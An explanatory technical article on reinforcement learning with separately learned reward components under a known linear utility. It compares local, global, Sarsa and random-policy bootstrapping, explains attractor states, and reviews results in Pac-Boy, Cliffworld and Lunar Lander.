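# Learning with separate reward components when the scalar utility is already known

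## What does it mean to split a reward whose total is already known?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, receives a number, the reward, after each action and learns to collect more reward over time. An engineer has usually built that number out of parts. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dam. The engineer adds up a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for the power generated at each time step and a negative reward for each step in which the farmers get too little water, and the agent receives only the sum.

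The engineer could also give the agent the separate numbers and the rule for adding them. Since the 1990s, researchers have built agents that learn from the separate numbers, often when the rule was fixed from the start and nobody meant to change it. Doing so with a fixed rule is slightly odd, and explaining why requires the field's basic concepts.

### States, policies and Q-values

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

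Suppose a delivery robot at its depot can either stay parked, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, or make a three-step trip to deliver a parcel. Each step of the trip gives a reward of −1 for energy use, and delivering the parcel at the third step adds 10. The rewards for the trip are therefore −1, −1 and 9.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

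$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

With a discount of 0.9, the trip has a return of $-1 - 0.9 + 0.81 \times 9 = 5.39$, which is better than the 0 for staying parked. With a discount of 0.3, its return is −0.49, so the robot should stay parked. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) points out that the discount is therefore part of what the designer wants rather than a fact about the roads and parcels.

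Since the environment may be random, and the policy too, agents work with expected returns. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for this step, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is the action that $\pi$ picks there. For an optimal policy, $a'$ is the action with the highest Q-value, so $Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,]$. An agent that knew $Q^*$ could act optimally without planning by taking the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

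The agent does not know $Q^*$, and normally it does not know the transition probabilities either. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, gets round this by keeping an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action and correcting it after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

The first two terms in the bracket, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, form the target, which is the reward the agent just received plus its discounted estimate of the next state's value. The whole bracket is the gap between the target and the current estimate, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that gap each update closes. Updating an estimate towards another estimate is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn from every step instead of waiting for the episode to end, but information about a reward spreads slowly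 to earlier states.

Suppose that the robot starts with all estimates at 0 and a learning rate of 0.5. After the first delivery, its estimates for driving on at the three points of the route are −0.5, −0.5 and 4.5. Only the last reflects the parcel's payment. After the second delivery they are about −0.98, 1.28 and 6.75, and the estimate for setting out from the depot does not rise above 0 until the fourth delivery. A robot that always took the action with the highest current estimate would have given up after the first trip, since −0.5 is worse than the 0 for parking. Such agents therefore also explore, typically by acting at random a small fraction of the time. Watkins and Peter Dayan showed in 1992 that the estimates converge to $Q^*$ if the agent stores one number for each state and action, keeps trying every action in every state, and shrinks the learning rate at a suitable pace. In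 large problems a neural network produces the estimates instead, and this guarantee no longer holds.

### Reward vectors and known utilities

The reward vector $\mathbf{r}_t$ lists each reward component received at time step $t$ separately. For the robot, with delivery listed first and energy second, the vectors are (0, −1), (0, −1) and (10, −1). Their discounted sum over time is a vector return. A Markov decision process with vector rewards is called multi-objective, and papers on the subject usually call the reward components "objectives".

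Vectors bring a difficulty that single numbers do not have. One policy may be better on the first component and worse on the second, and nothing in the vectors settles which policy to prefer. The missing piece is the utility function $u$ (older papers call it a scalarisation function), which turns a vector of returns into the one number to be maximised. The simplest kind is a linear utility, a weighted sum:

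$$u(\mathbf{V}) = w_1 V_1 + w_2 V_2 + \dots + w_n V_n$$

A mine is a good example, taken from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014). Each component is the number of kilos of one mineral, each weight is that mineral's price per kilo, and the utility is the money earned. The survey assumes that the weights are positive and add up to 1, but this is only a convention. The robot has a weight of 1 on both components, and halving both weights so that they add up to 1 would halve every value without changing any decision.

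A linear utility can be applied at each step. The weighted sum of a reward vector's components is a single number, the composite reward, and the discounted sum of composite rewards equals the utility of the vector return. A weighted sum is less restrictive than it looks, because each component can be any function of the state. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) found that all eight of the standard simulated control tasks they used already computed their rewards as sums of this kind but did not report the terms separately. In Lunar Lander, where the agent must set a spacecraft down on a pad, the reward has nine terms: penalties for firing the main engine, firing the side engines and crashing; a reward for landing; a bonus for each of the two legs that touches the ground; and three smaller terms that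 favor staying upright, close to the pad and slow.

Researchers often use reward vectors because the utility is unknown when learning starts. Roijers and colleagues distinguish three situations, and the utility is unknown in two of them. Their example is a public transport system that has to trade travel time against pollution. In the "unknown weights" scenario, the price of pollution credits changes daily, so it is useful to compute in advance a set of policies that contains a good one for every price. In the "decision support" scenario, nobody can say what an hour of a commuter's time or a spoilt view is worth, so the planners may prefer to choose from a range of finished policies. Hayes and colleagues later added three more situations, in which people's preferences change over time or become known only while the agent is learning.

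The remaining scenario in the older list is "known weights", which the newer guide calls the known utility function scenario. The utility is known before learning begins, and the agent must produce one policy, which is then used. The robot, the lander and the dam are all examples. Roijers and colleagues argue that multi-objective methods have a place in this scenario, but their argument relies on utilities that are not weighted sums. When the utility is linear and the weights are known, they write that the presence of several objectives "poses no difficulties", because one can apply the weights to each reward vector and solve the resulting ordinary problem.

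### Why the component values add up

Suppose that an agent keeps the components apart anyway. For each one it can define a component value $Q_i^\pi(s,a)$, the expected discounted sum of that component alone when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The component values and the ordinary Q-value of the composite reward stand in a simple relation, which MacGlashan and colleagues prove in an appendix. Write $r_{i,t}$ for component $i$ of the reward at time $t$. Then

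$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i\, r_{i,t}\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i \sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^\pi(s,a)$$

The second expression only changes the order of addition. The third uses the linearity of expectation, which means that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This holds even when the components are not independent, so it does not matter that the parcel's payment and the third step's energy cost always arrive together.

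The robot's trip shows the change of order directly. Each cell below holds a reward after discounting.

| | Delivery | Energy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (× 1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Step 2 (× 0.9) | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Step 3 (× 0.81) | 8.1 | −0.81 | 7.29 |
| Total | 8.1 | −2.71 | 5.39 |

An agent with a single composite reward adds across the rows first, which gives −1, −0.9 and 7.29, for a total of 5.39. Adding down the columns first gives a delivery value of 8.1 and an energy value of −2.71, which also sum to 5.39. The two totals still match when outcomes are random. If one customer in five is out and the robot gets no delivery reward for the trip, the delivery value falls to 6.48, the energy value stays at −2.71, and the total is 3.77 either way. The individual cells are also informative. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) includes a method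 that splits an agent's value by time step as well as by component, to show when each kind of reward arrives.

An agent can learn the component values by bootstrapping too, with one Bellman recursion per component. Applied backwards from the customer, the recursions give the robot value pairs of (10, −1) for the last step, (9, −1.9) for the last two steps and (8.1, −2.71) for the whole trip. These pairs sum to 9, 7.1 and 5.39, the values for the composite reward.

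The proof requires every expectation to be taken over the same distribution of futures, the one produced by the policy $\pi$. The equality can fail if each component's value instead assumes that the agent will go on to do whatever is best for that component. The components must also share one discount, so that the same power of $\gamma$ multiplies all their rewards at each step.

Because the weights are outside the expectations, we can use the component values to evaluate an old policy under new weights without further learning. If the weight on energy doubles, the trip is worth $8.1 - 2 \times 2.71 = 2.68$. If the weight triples, the trip is worth −0.03, slightly less than staying parked, which is worth 0 under any weights. Parking is the only alternative in this small problem, so the robot should then stay at home. In a larger problem there may be a better policy that the agent has never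 followed, such as a slower route that uses less energy, and the old component values contain no information about it. MacGlashan and colleagues list among their method's limitations that component values describe the agent's current policy, not the one it would learn if the weights changed.

### The puzzle, and three answers

In the known-utility setting, though, the weights stay fixed, and the proof becomes an argument against splitting the reward. It shows that a policy has the same value whether that value is computed from the composite reward or from the components, so the ranking of policies and the best policy are also the same. Under a linear utility, an ordinary agent that sees only the composite reward can in principle learn to do everything that an agent with the full reward vector can do. The agent with the vector also has to estimate more quantities, nine in Lunar Lander instead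 of one.

In their survey, Roijers and colleagues describe the linear case with known weights as the one setting in multi-objective reinforcement learning that needs no special methods, and also the most commonly studied. In most of that work, the only change to the standard algorithm was to learn a vector of values and apply the weights when choosing an action.

People give three reasons for splitting a known reward. The first is that it may speed up learning, because the total may depend on everything in the state while each component depends on only a few features, and several small estimation problems may be easier than one large one. The second is that components can help explain decisions. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking a household robot why it smashed a vase. With a scalar reward, it might answer that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451, whereas with separate components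 it might answer that swerving would have saved the vase but carried a 0.5% higher risk of running into the dog. The third is that some known utilities are not linear, and for these, applying the utility to each step's rewards and adding up the results generally gives the wrong total.

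## Which future actions should each component's value assume?

The component values add up to the composite Q-value only if they all assume the same policy, and an agent that is still learning has no settled policy. Q-learning handles this by assuming that the agent will take the best next action. With several components, "best" is ambiguous, because the best next action for delivery may be the worst for energy.

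### Four rules for the next action

Researchers have tried four answers, and the rest of the algorithm is the same for all of them. At each step the agent

1. adds up the weighted component values of each action and takes the action with the highest total, or occasionally a random action in order to explore;
2. observes the reward vector and the next state $s'$;
3. moves each component's estimate towards that component's own reward plus its discounted value in the next state:

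$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r_i + \gamma V_i(s') - Q_i(s,a) \,\right]$$

Only the next-state value $V_i(s')$ differs. In the table, $m$ is the number of actions.

| Rule | $V_i(s')$ | Next action it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Local | $\max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$ | the best one for component $i$ |
| Global | $Q_i(s',a^+)$, where $a^+$ maximises $\sum_j w_j Q_j(s',a')$ | the best one for the weighted sum |
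| Sarsa | $Q_i(s',a_{t+1})$ | the one the agent really takes next |
| Random-policy | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$ | any action, with equal probability |

Local bootstrapping runs one ordinary Q-learner per component and adds up the results. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) used it for the basic form of its agent, but used random-policy values for the video game Ms. Pac-Man. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) adapted global bootstrapping from an older algorithm for teams of agents and called it decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) compared local, global and random-policy bootstrapping, which it called egocentric, empathic and agnostic planning.

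A small change to the delivery robot example shows how much the rules can differ. Suppose the robot may give up after the first step of the trip, which ends the episode with a reward of 0. Finishing the trip from there has a delivery value of 9 and an energy value of −1.9, as before, and giving up has a value of 0 for both. Each rule then converges to a different pair of values for setting out from the depot. In the Sarsa row, the robot acts at random one time in ten, so it gives up on one trip in twenty.

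| Rule | Delivery | Energy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 8.1 | −1 | 7.1 |
| Global | 8.1 | −2.71 | 5.39 |
| Sarsa | 7.695 | −2.625 | 5.07 |
| Random-policy | 4.05 | −1.855 | 2.195 |

The best policy is to finish the trip, and the global row gives its true values. In the local row, the delivery value assumes that the robot finishes the trip, and the energy value assumes that it gives up. The robot cannot do both, so no policy earns 7.1. The Sarsa row is correct for a robot that keeps exploring at that rate, and the random-policy row is correct for a robot that chooses by coin toss.

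Expected Sarsa, a common variant of Sarsa, averages over the possible next actions, weighting each by the probability that the agent would pick it. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines this variant with reward components and computes the probabilities from the total Q-value. Computing them from each component's own Q-values would bring back the local assumption. The global rule also works with large neural networks. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023), each component has its own image network, which estimates that component's value for every pixel the robot could act on. All the networks bootstrap on the pixel with the highest total value.

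### Why local bootstrapping overestimates

Let $a^+$ be the action with the highest weighted total in some state. For each component, the value of its own best action is at least as high as its value for $a^+$. If we multiply by the weights and add up, we get

$$\sum_i w_i \max_a Q_i(s,a) \;\ge\; \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s,a^+) \;=\; \max_a \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s,a)$$

The left side is the value that local bootstrapping passes back to earlier states, and the right side is the value that Q-learning on the composite reward would pass back. They are equal only if a single action is best for every component with positive weight. The argument requires nonnegative weights, but this doesn't really restrict the method, since a penalty can be a component with negative rewards and a positive weight, like the robot's energy.

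The same inequality holds for the values the agent converges to. No policy collects more of a component than the policy that maximises that component alone, so the sum of the separately maximised values is at least the optimal composite value.

Local bootstrapping overestimates values by an amount that depends on the state. The excess is zero where the components agree on the best action and large where they disagree, which biases the agent toward those states of disagreement. A uniform overestimate would do no harm, because the agent only compares actions.

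### Attractors

Laroche and colleagues give the simplest case. An agent can reach goal 1, reach goal 2 or stay where it is, and reaching either goal ends the episode. Suppose both goals are worth 1 and the discount is 0.9. The component for goal 1 gives a value of 1 to reaching goal 1 and 0 to reaching goal 2. It gives staying a value of 0.9, on the assumption that the agent will go to goal 1 one step later. The component for goal 2 gives the same values with the goals swapped. The totals are 1 for reaching either goal and 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 for staying.

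So the agent stays. One step later it is in the same state with the same values, so it stays forever and its return is 0. Under global bootstrapping, staying is worth 0.9, because both components assume the same next action, which reaches only one goal. Under random-policy bootstrapping, staying is worth about 0.86. In both cases the agent goes to a goal immediately.

The agent can also get stuck when the goals have unequal rewards. If they are worth $r_1$ and $r_2$, it stays put whenever $\gamma(r_1 + r_2)$ is greater than the larger of the two, so with goals worth 3 and 1 it never moves at any discount factor above 0.75. Laroche and colleagues compare this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it is equally hungry and thirsty and cannot choose. They point out that a coin toss would solve the donkey's problem, which is a tie, whereas the agent strictly prefers the wrong action.

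They call a state an attractor if

$$\max_a \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s,a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_i w_i \max_a Q_i(s,a)$$

where the $Q_i$ are the values that local bootstrapping learns. The right side is the value of an action that leaves the agent where it is, so in an attractor the agent prefers to stay if it can. It can also get stuck without such an action. If "stay" moves the agent at random among several similar states, each with the same two goals in reach, it will wander among them and never go to a goal.

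Attractors arise in ordinary navigation as well, where reaching one goal does not end the episode. In another example from the same paper, an agent on a grid has a wall to its south and three fruits, each worth 1 and two moves away, to the north, east and west. A step towards one fruit leaves it one move away and the other two three moves away. A step into the wall leaves all three two moves away. Local bootstrapping gives

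$$Q(\text{towards a fruit}) = \gamma + 2\gamma^3, \qquad Q(\text{into the wall}) = 3\gamma^2$$

With a discount of 0.9 these are 2.36 and 2.43, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely. The highest return it could actually get on an open floor is about 1.88, from eating the fruits one after another on its 2nd, 6th and 10th moves. The value of walking into the wall is higher than this because each fruit's value assumes that the agent will go straight to that fruit. The difference $3\gamma^2 - \gamma - 2\gamma^3$ equals $\gamma(2\gamma - 1)(1 - \gamma)$, so walking into the wall has the higher value at every discount between 0.5 and 1.

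A low enough discount removes the problem. Laroche and colleagues prove that a state cannot be an attractor if the task is deterministic, some action can undo the effect of each action, no reward is negative, and

$$\gamma \le \frac{1}{m-1}$$

The proof compares moving with staying. Group the components by the action that is best for them, and add up the weighted best values within each group. Let $L$ be the total of the largest group and $R$ the combined total of the others. If the agent takes the largest group's action, that group keeps its full value $L$. The other components keep at least $\gamma^2 R$, because the agent can return to where it started in two steps and lose nothing on the way. Staying is worth $\gamma(L + R)$. Moving is therefore at least as good if $L + \gamma^2 R \ge \gamma(L + R)$, which simplifies to $L \ge \gamma R$. There are $m - 1$ other groups and none is larger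 than $L$, so $R \le (m-1)L$, and the bound on $\gamma$ guarantees $L \ge \gamma R$.

With four directions of movement the bound is 1/3, and an agent surrounded by four equal goals is in an attractor at any discount above that. The agent is trapped there only if it has an action that keeps it in place, and that action cannot also lead to a goal. In practice the bound therefore relaxes to $1/(m-2)$, or 1/2 for four actions, which is the threshold in the three-fruit example.

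A task has no attractors at any discount if, for every component, no action is worse than wasting a turn. Scheduling can meet this condition when each job's progress has its own component. Navigation usually fails it, since a step towards one goal is often a step away from another. Even without attractors, local bootstrapping guarantees only that the agent keeps making progress on something, and its policy may still be poor. Lowering the discount also changes the problem. At a discount of 0.3, for example, the delivery robot's optimal policy is to stay parked.

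### What has a proof behind it

The argument for Sarsa goes back to Russell and Zimdars (2003), who built an agent out of subagents in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Each subagent has its own reward component and learning process, and reports its Q-values to an arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. The agent reaches a globally optimal policy if every subagent runs Sarsa, but a suboptimal one if they all run Q-learning.

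Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference in terms of control. A subagent does not decide what the agent does next. Sarsa updates it with the action the agent actually took, while Q-learning updates it with the action the subagent would have taken on its own. They focus on a different weakness of adding Q-values, which is sensitivity to the scale of each component's rewards. In a small world where a rabbit looks for food and avoids a wolf, they multiplied the wolf component's rewards by ten, and the summed Sarsa agent converged to a lower score. This is a serious defect for programmers who want to combine components written by different people. When the utility is known, however, multiplying a component by ten means giving it ten times the weight, and an agent that solves the resulting problem is behaving correctly.

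Sarsa's guarantee applies only to the values of the policy the agent follows while learning, including its exploration. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that people usually switch exploration off when they deploy the agent, so the component values then describe a policy it no longer follows. Reducing exploration to almost nothing during training does not solve the problem, because the researchers want to compare the chosen action with the rejected ones, and an agent that rarely tries the rejected actions never learns accurate values for them.

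Global bootstrapping avoids this because its target uses the greedy action even when the agent explores. Juozapaitis and colleagues make two claims about its convergence. The first is that the total converges to $Q^*$. The standard proof covers this, because the weighted sum of the drQ updates is the ordinary Q-learning update for the composite reward. The second is that each component value converges to that component's true value under the optimal policy. This needs a new argument, because the usual proof relies on each update shrinking the largest error in the table by a constant factor. For a single component in drQ, that can fail early on, since the next action in its target depends on the other components, whose estimates are still changing. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the shrinking starts after a finite number of updates.

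Their theorem has the same conditions as the Q-learning convergence theorem, including learning rates that sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. It is also stated for "the" optimal policy, although ties can produce more than one. In the two-goal example, both goals are equally good, so the agent's tie-break determines whether the 0.9 for staying belongs entirely to goal 1 or entirely to goal 2. If the tie-break keeps changing, the total is still right, but there is no single correct pair of component values to converge to.

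Laroche and colleagues also prove that global bootstrapping is optimal. They add up the components' Bellman equations to get the Bellman optimality equation for the composite reward, which has only one solution. Their proof requires every component to have the full state as input, but a main attraction of splitting the reward is that each component can be learned without most of the state. If a component's input includes only one fruit and the agent's position, it isn't enough to determine the agent's next action, which also depends on the other fruits and any nearby dangers. The component must then use an approximation of the agent's choice, so the proof no longer applies.

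Local and random-policy bootstrapping still converge in this situation if each component's partial state is Markov, meaning that it contains everything needed to predict its own next value. This result comes from a theorem by van Seijen and colleagues, which does not guarantee that the methods converge to good values.

### Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues tested the rules in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man on an 11 × 11 grid. The maze has 76 open positions, and each one except the starting position has a 50% chance of containing a fruit. Two ghosts move at random. The agent gets 1 for each fruit and −10 for touching a ghost, and a game ends when the last fruit is gone or after 300 steps. The possible arrangements of fruits and ghosts give the game about $10^{28}$ states.

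The reward splits into one component per fruit position and one per ghost. A fruit component takes only the agent's position as input and is active only while its fruit is there. A ghost component takes the positions of the agent and the component's ghost, which have 5,776 combinations, so plain tables are enough. Training lasted 50 epochs of 20,000 steps, with 80 test games after each epoch. The maximum score averages 37.5, and an agent that moves at random scores about −80.

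With local bootstrapping at a discount of 0.9, the agent went straight to the center of the maze and waited there, dodging ghosts perfectly when they came close. It scored barely better than a linear Q-learning baseline with the same inputs. This is the attractor that the theory describes, though the game was not designed to produce one. At a discount of 0.4, which lies between the strict bound of 1/3 and the practical bound of 1/2, local bootstrapping was close to optimal. Global bootstrapping at 0.9 was also close to optimal after about 10 epochs, although its components saw only part of the state and no proof covered this case. The local agent at 0.4 learned slightly faster than the global agent and tended to finish games about 20 turns sooner. The random-policy agent at 0.9 came fairly close but rarely ate all the fruits. A standard deep Q-network trained on maze images and the composite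 reward was far from optimal and sometimes ran into ghosts.

The short-sighted agent did well because collecting fruits in the fewest moves is a version of the travelling salesman problem, and always going for the closest fruits, which is what a low discount factor produces, is a good approximate solution. The local values are also easier to learn. In a separate test on a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits, Laroche and colleagues trained a neural network directly on the correct values for 1,000 random states, then let the agent move to whichever neighboring cell had the highest predicted value. The local target gave a clearly worse policy than the true optimal return when the values were perfect, but a better one when the network had learned from only 1,000 examples, because the optimal return depends on the best order for visiting all the fruits and the local value only on the distance to each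 one. Giving the network a separate output for each fruit sped up training further. The local agent's performance collapsed as the discount factor approached 1, which Laroche and colleagues attribute to attractors.

A low discount makes learning more sensitive to noisy rewards. A second round of Pac-Boy experiments added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1 to every component's reward at every step. Global bootstrapping did better with the larger noise than local bootstrapping did with the smaller, which has a hundredth of the variance. This is probably because of how each discount shrinks distant rewards. A fruit that the agent would eat on its tenth move is worth $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$ at the higher discount and $0.4^9 \approx 0.0003$ at the lower one, far below the noise. The local agent could only detect fruits close to it, and it could not use a higher discount without getting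 stuck.

This is good evidence about the rules in one game, but that game suits the low-discount agent because its fruits are plentiful and its rewards are exact unless someone adds noise. The comparison also tested random-policy and global bootstrapping at only one discount each. The attractor theorem doesn't cover the ghosts, because they move at random and carry a penalty, so the bound suggests what will happen in Pac-Boy but doesn't guarantee it.

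### What random-policy values get wrong near danger

Because random-policy bootstrapping takes no maximum, the component values add up exactly to the value of the composite reward under a uniformly random policy. Van Seijen and colleagues show this with the same change of order as in the previous section. The weakness is that these values assume random future actions. Taking the action with the highest random-policy value guarantees a policy at least as good as acting at random, which is a low standard.

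An agent can cross a bridge two cells long to reach a treasure worth 10, or walk away for 0. On each cell it can go forward or step off either side, which gives a reward of −10 and ends the episode. With a discount of 0.9, crossing is worth 8.1, and a competent agent never falls. A random policy falls with probability 2/3 on each cell. Its value is $(10 - 10 - 10)/3 \approx -3.3$ on the second cell and $(0.9 \times (-3.3) - 10 - 10)/3 \approx -7.7$ on the first. Stepping onto the bridge is then worth about −6.9, so an agent that relies on these values walks away. Local bootstrapping gets this case right because going forward is best for both the treasure component and the falling component.

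The ghosts have the same effect in Pac-Boy. An agent moving at random near a ghost is quite likely to hit it, and the penalty for one collision equals the reward for ten fruits. While dozens of fruits are left, their combined value outweighs the danger. When only a few remain, the ghost components dominate the sum even if the ghosts are far away, and the agent keeps its distance instead of finishing the level. Laroche and colleagues attribute this behavior to global bootstrapping in one passage of the Pac-Boy results, but they almost certainly mean the random-policy agent, because the remedy they refer to there comes from the Ms. Pac-Man work, which used random-policy values. That remedy was to rescale the components according to the number of fruits left.

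Random-policy values can work well in tasks without much danger. van Seijen and colleagues tried both targets on a 10 × 10 grid with five fruits and no ghosts. Their split agent learned best from random-policy values, while the ordinary deep Q-network learned best from the usual optimal ones. In some settings, random-policy values even lead to an optimal policy. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves this for language models that solve problems step by step and receive a reward if the outcome is correct. The random-policy value of a step is then the probability that random continuations from it will reach a correct answer. A step that cannot lead to a correct answer has a value of 0, so the agent avoids it whenever another step can. The bridge is different because random-policy values count the penalty for falling against a path that the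 agent could have followed safely.

### Cliffworld and Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared local, global and Sarsa bootstrapping in Cliffworld, a small grid with four reward components: cliffs (−10), gold bars (10), a monster, and two treasures worth 1 and 15. The monster's penalty is 20 in their text but 2 in the caption of their map. An episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure, but not when it collects gold. The best policy goes around and along the cliffs to the larger treasure and avoids the monster. The discount factor was 0.99. Each component had a linear network whose only input was the agent's position, which amounts to a table, so we can infer little about neural networks from a failure here.

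In results averaged over five runs, global and Sarsa bootstrapping learned the optimal policy, but local bootstrapping did not. Because the grid is small and its rules are known, Juozapaitis and colleagues could also calculate the true component values of each agent's policy at a given point in training. The average error of the learned values fell to nearly zero for global and Sarsa bootstrapping but stayed large for local bootstrapping.

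The failure comes from an attractor right next to the goal. In the cell below the treasure, the agent with local bootstrapping moves right, into the wall, until the episode runs out. One move into the wall lowers the treasure component's value by only 0.15, since going up at once is worth 15 and going up one step later is worth $0.99 \times 15 = 14.85$. For the gold component, going up ends the episode and is worth 0, while after any other action the agent could still walk back for the gold. Moving into the wall therefore has a higher total value than going up if the gold component adds more than 0.15. The disagreement over the monster's penalty does not affect this explanation, because neither component involves the monster.

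Local bootstrapping also failed in Lunar Lander, where the networks had a hidden layer of 64 units. The other two agents learned to land consistently, while the local agent's policy kept getting worse until it crashed on purpose or drifted out of the frame. Its component values showed that it preferred doing nothing to firing an engine because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and tilting. The delivery robot example suggests that this happens because, under the local rule, the crash component's value assumes the engines will fire in time to prevent a crash, while the fuel component's value assumes they will never fire again. Doing nothing therefore seems to avoid both the crash and the fuel penalties until a crash is unavoidable.

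## When does splitting the reward leave learning unchanged?

Global bootstrapping avoids the failures in Cliffworld and Lunar Lander because it updates every component using the same next action. But if the agent keeps its values in a table, global bootstrapping learns no faster than ordinary Q-learning, because the two choose the same actions at every step.

### Adding up the component updates

Suppose one agent runs Q-learning on the composite reward and another runs global bootstrapping on the reward vector. They use the same learning rate and discount, and the weighted sum of the second agent's starting values equals the first agent's starting values. Starting all values at zero meets this last condition.

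After each step the second agent updates every component of the state and action it has just tried. If we multiply each update by its weight and add them up, the new total is

$$\sum_i w_i Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\sum_i w_i r_i + \gamma \sum_i w_i Q_i(s',a^+) - \sum_i w_i Q_i(s,a)\Big]$$

The first sum in the bracket is the composite reward $r$. The second is the total value of $a^+$, which is by definition the action with the highest total, so it equals the maximum over next actions. Writing $Q$ for the total, we get

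$$Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\big]$$

This is the ordinary Q-learning update, so if the two agents' totals matched before the step, they match after it. Both agents choose actions using only the totals. If they also explore with the same random numbers and break ties in the same way, they take the same next action and see the same result, so their totals stay equal after every later update. This equivalence holds throughout learning, while the convergence proofs for global bootstrapping cover only the values that learning eventually reaches.

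Take the delivery robot that may give up after the first step of its trip. Suppose its current estimates for setting out are 4 for delivery and −2 for energy. At the next point, its estimates for driving on are 6 and −1.5, and giving up is worth 0 on both. The robot sets out and receives the reward vector (0, −1). With a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount of 0.9, the updates are

| | Old estimate | Target | New estimate |
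|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 4 | 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Energy | −2 | −1 + 0.9 × (−1.5) = −2.35 | −2.175 |
| Sum of the two | 2 | 3.05 | 2.525 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 2 | −1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 3.05 | 2.525 |

The same argument works for the Sarsa and random-policy rules, each of which matches a scalar algorithm that uses the same rule for the next action. The argument fails for local bootstrapping because the components need not use the same next action.

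The split agent therefore does more arithmetic but learns no better policy from the same experience. Its only advantage is that it breaks each value into components.

### Shared linear features

The result also holds for some agents that do not use tables. In linear function approximation, a list of numbers $\phi(s,a)$, the features, describes each state and action, and the agent estimates the value as a weighted sum of them. Give each component its own list of parameters $\theta_i$, and let $\delta_i$ be the bracket in that component's update. Then

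$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha\, \delta_i\, \phi(s,a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_i w_i \theta_i \leftarrow \sum_i w_i \theta_i + \alpha \Big(\sum_i w_i \delta_i\Big) \phi(s,a)$$

The weighted sum of the $\delta_i$ is the ordinary Q-learning error, as before, so the combined parameters follow the same path as those of an ordinary linear learner. A table is the special case with one feature for each state and action. Q-learning with linear features can diverge, and if it does, the split version diverges too.

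Splitting the reward leaves learning unchanged here only because every component uses the same features. In a related result, *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that learning successor features, which predict the discounted future sum of each feature, produces the same sequence of value estimates as learning the value directly with a linear method.

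### Splitting by discount factor

The closest published theorem concerns a different kind of split. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, leave the reward whole and divide its value by time horizon. They choose a rising series of discounts $\gamma_0 < \gamma_1 < \dots < \gamma_Z$ that ends at the one they care about, and define

$$W_0 = V_{\gamma_0}, \qquad W_z = V_{\gamma_z} - V_{\gamma_{z-1}}$$

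Each part is the extra value that comes from looking a little further ahead, and the parts add up to $V_{\gamma_Z}$. For the robot's full trip, with rewards of −1, −1 and 9, the value is −1 at a discount of 0, 0.75 at 0.5 and 5.39 at 0.9. The three parts are therefore −1, 1.75 and 4.64. The agent can learn each part by bootstrapping, because

$$W_z(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\gamma_z - \gamma_{z-1})\, V_{\gamma_{z-1}}(s') + \gamma_z W_z(s')\big]$$

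This is a Bellman equation in which the value at the next shorter horizon plays the part of the reward.

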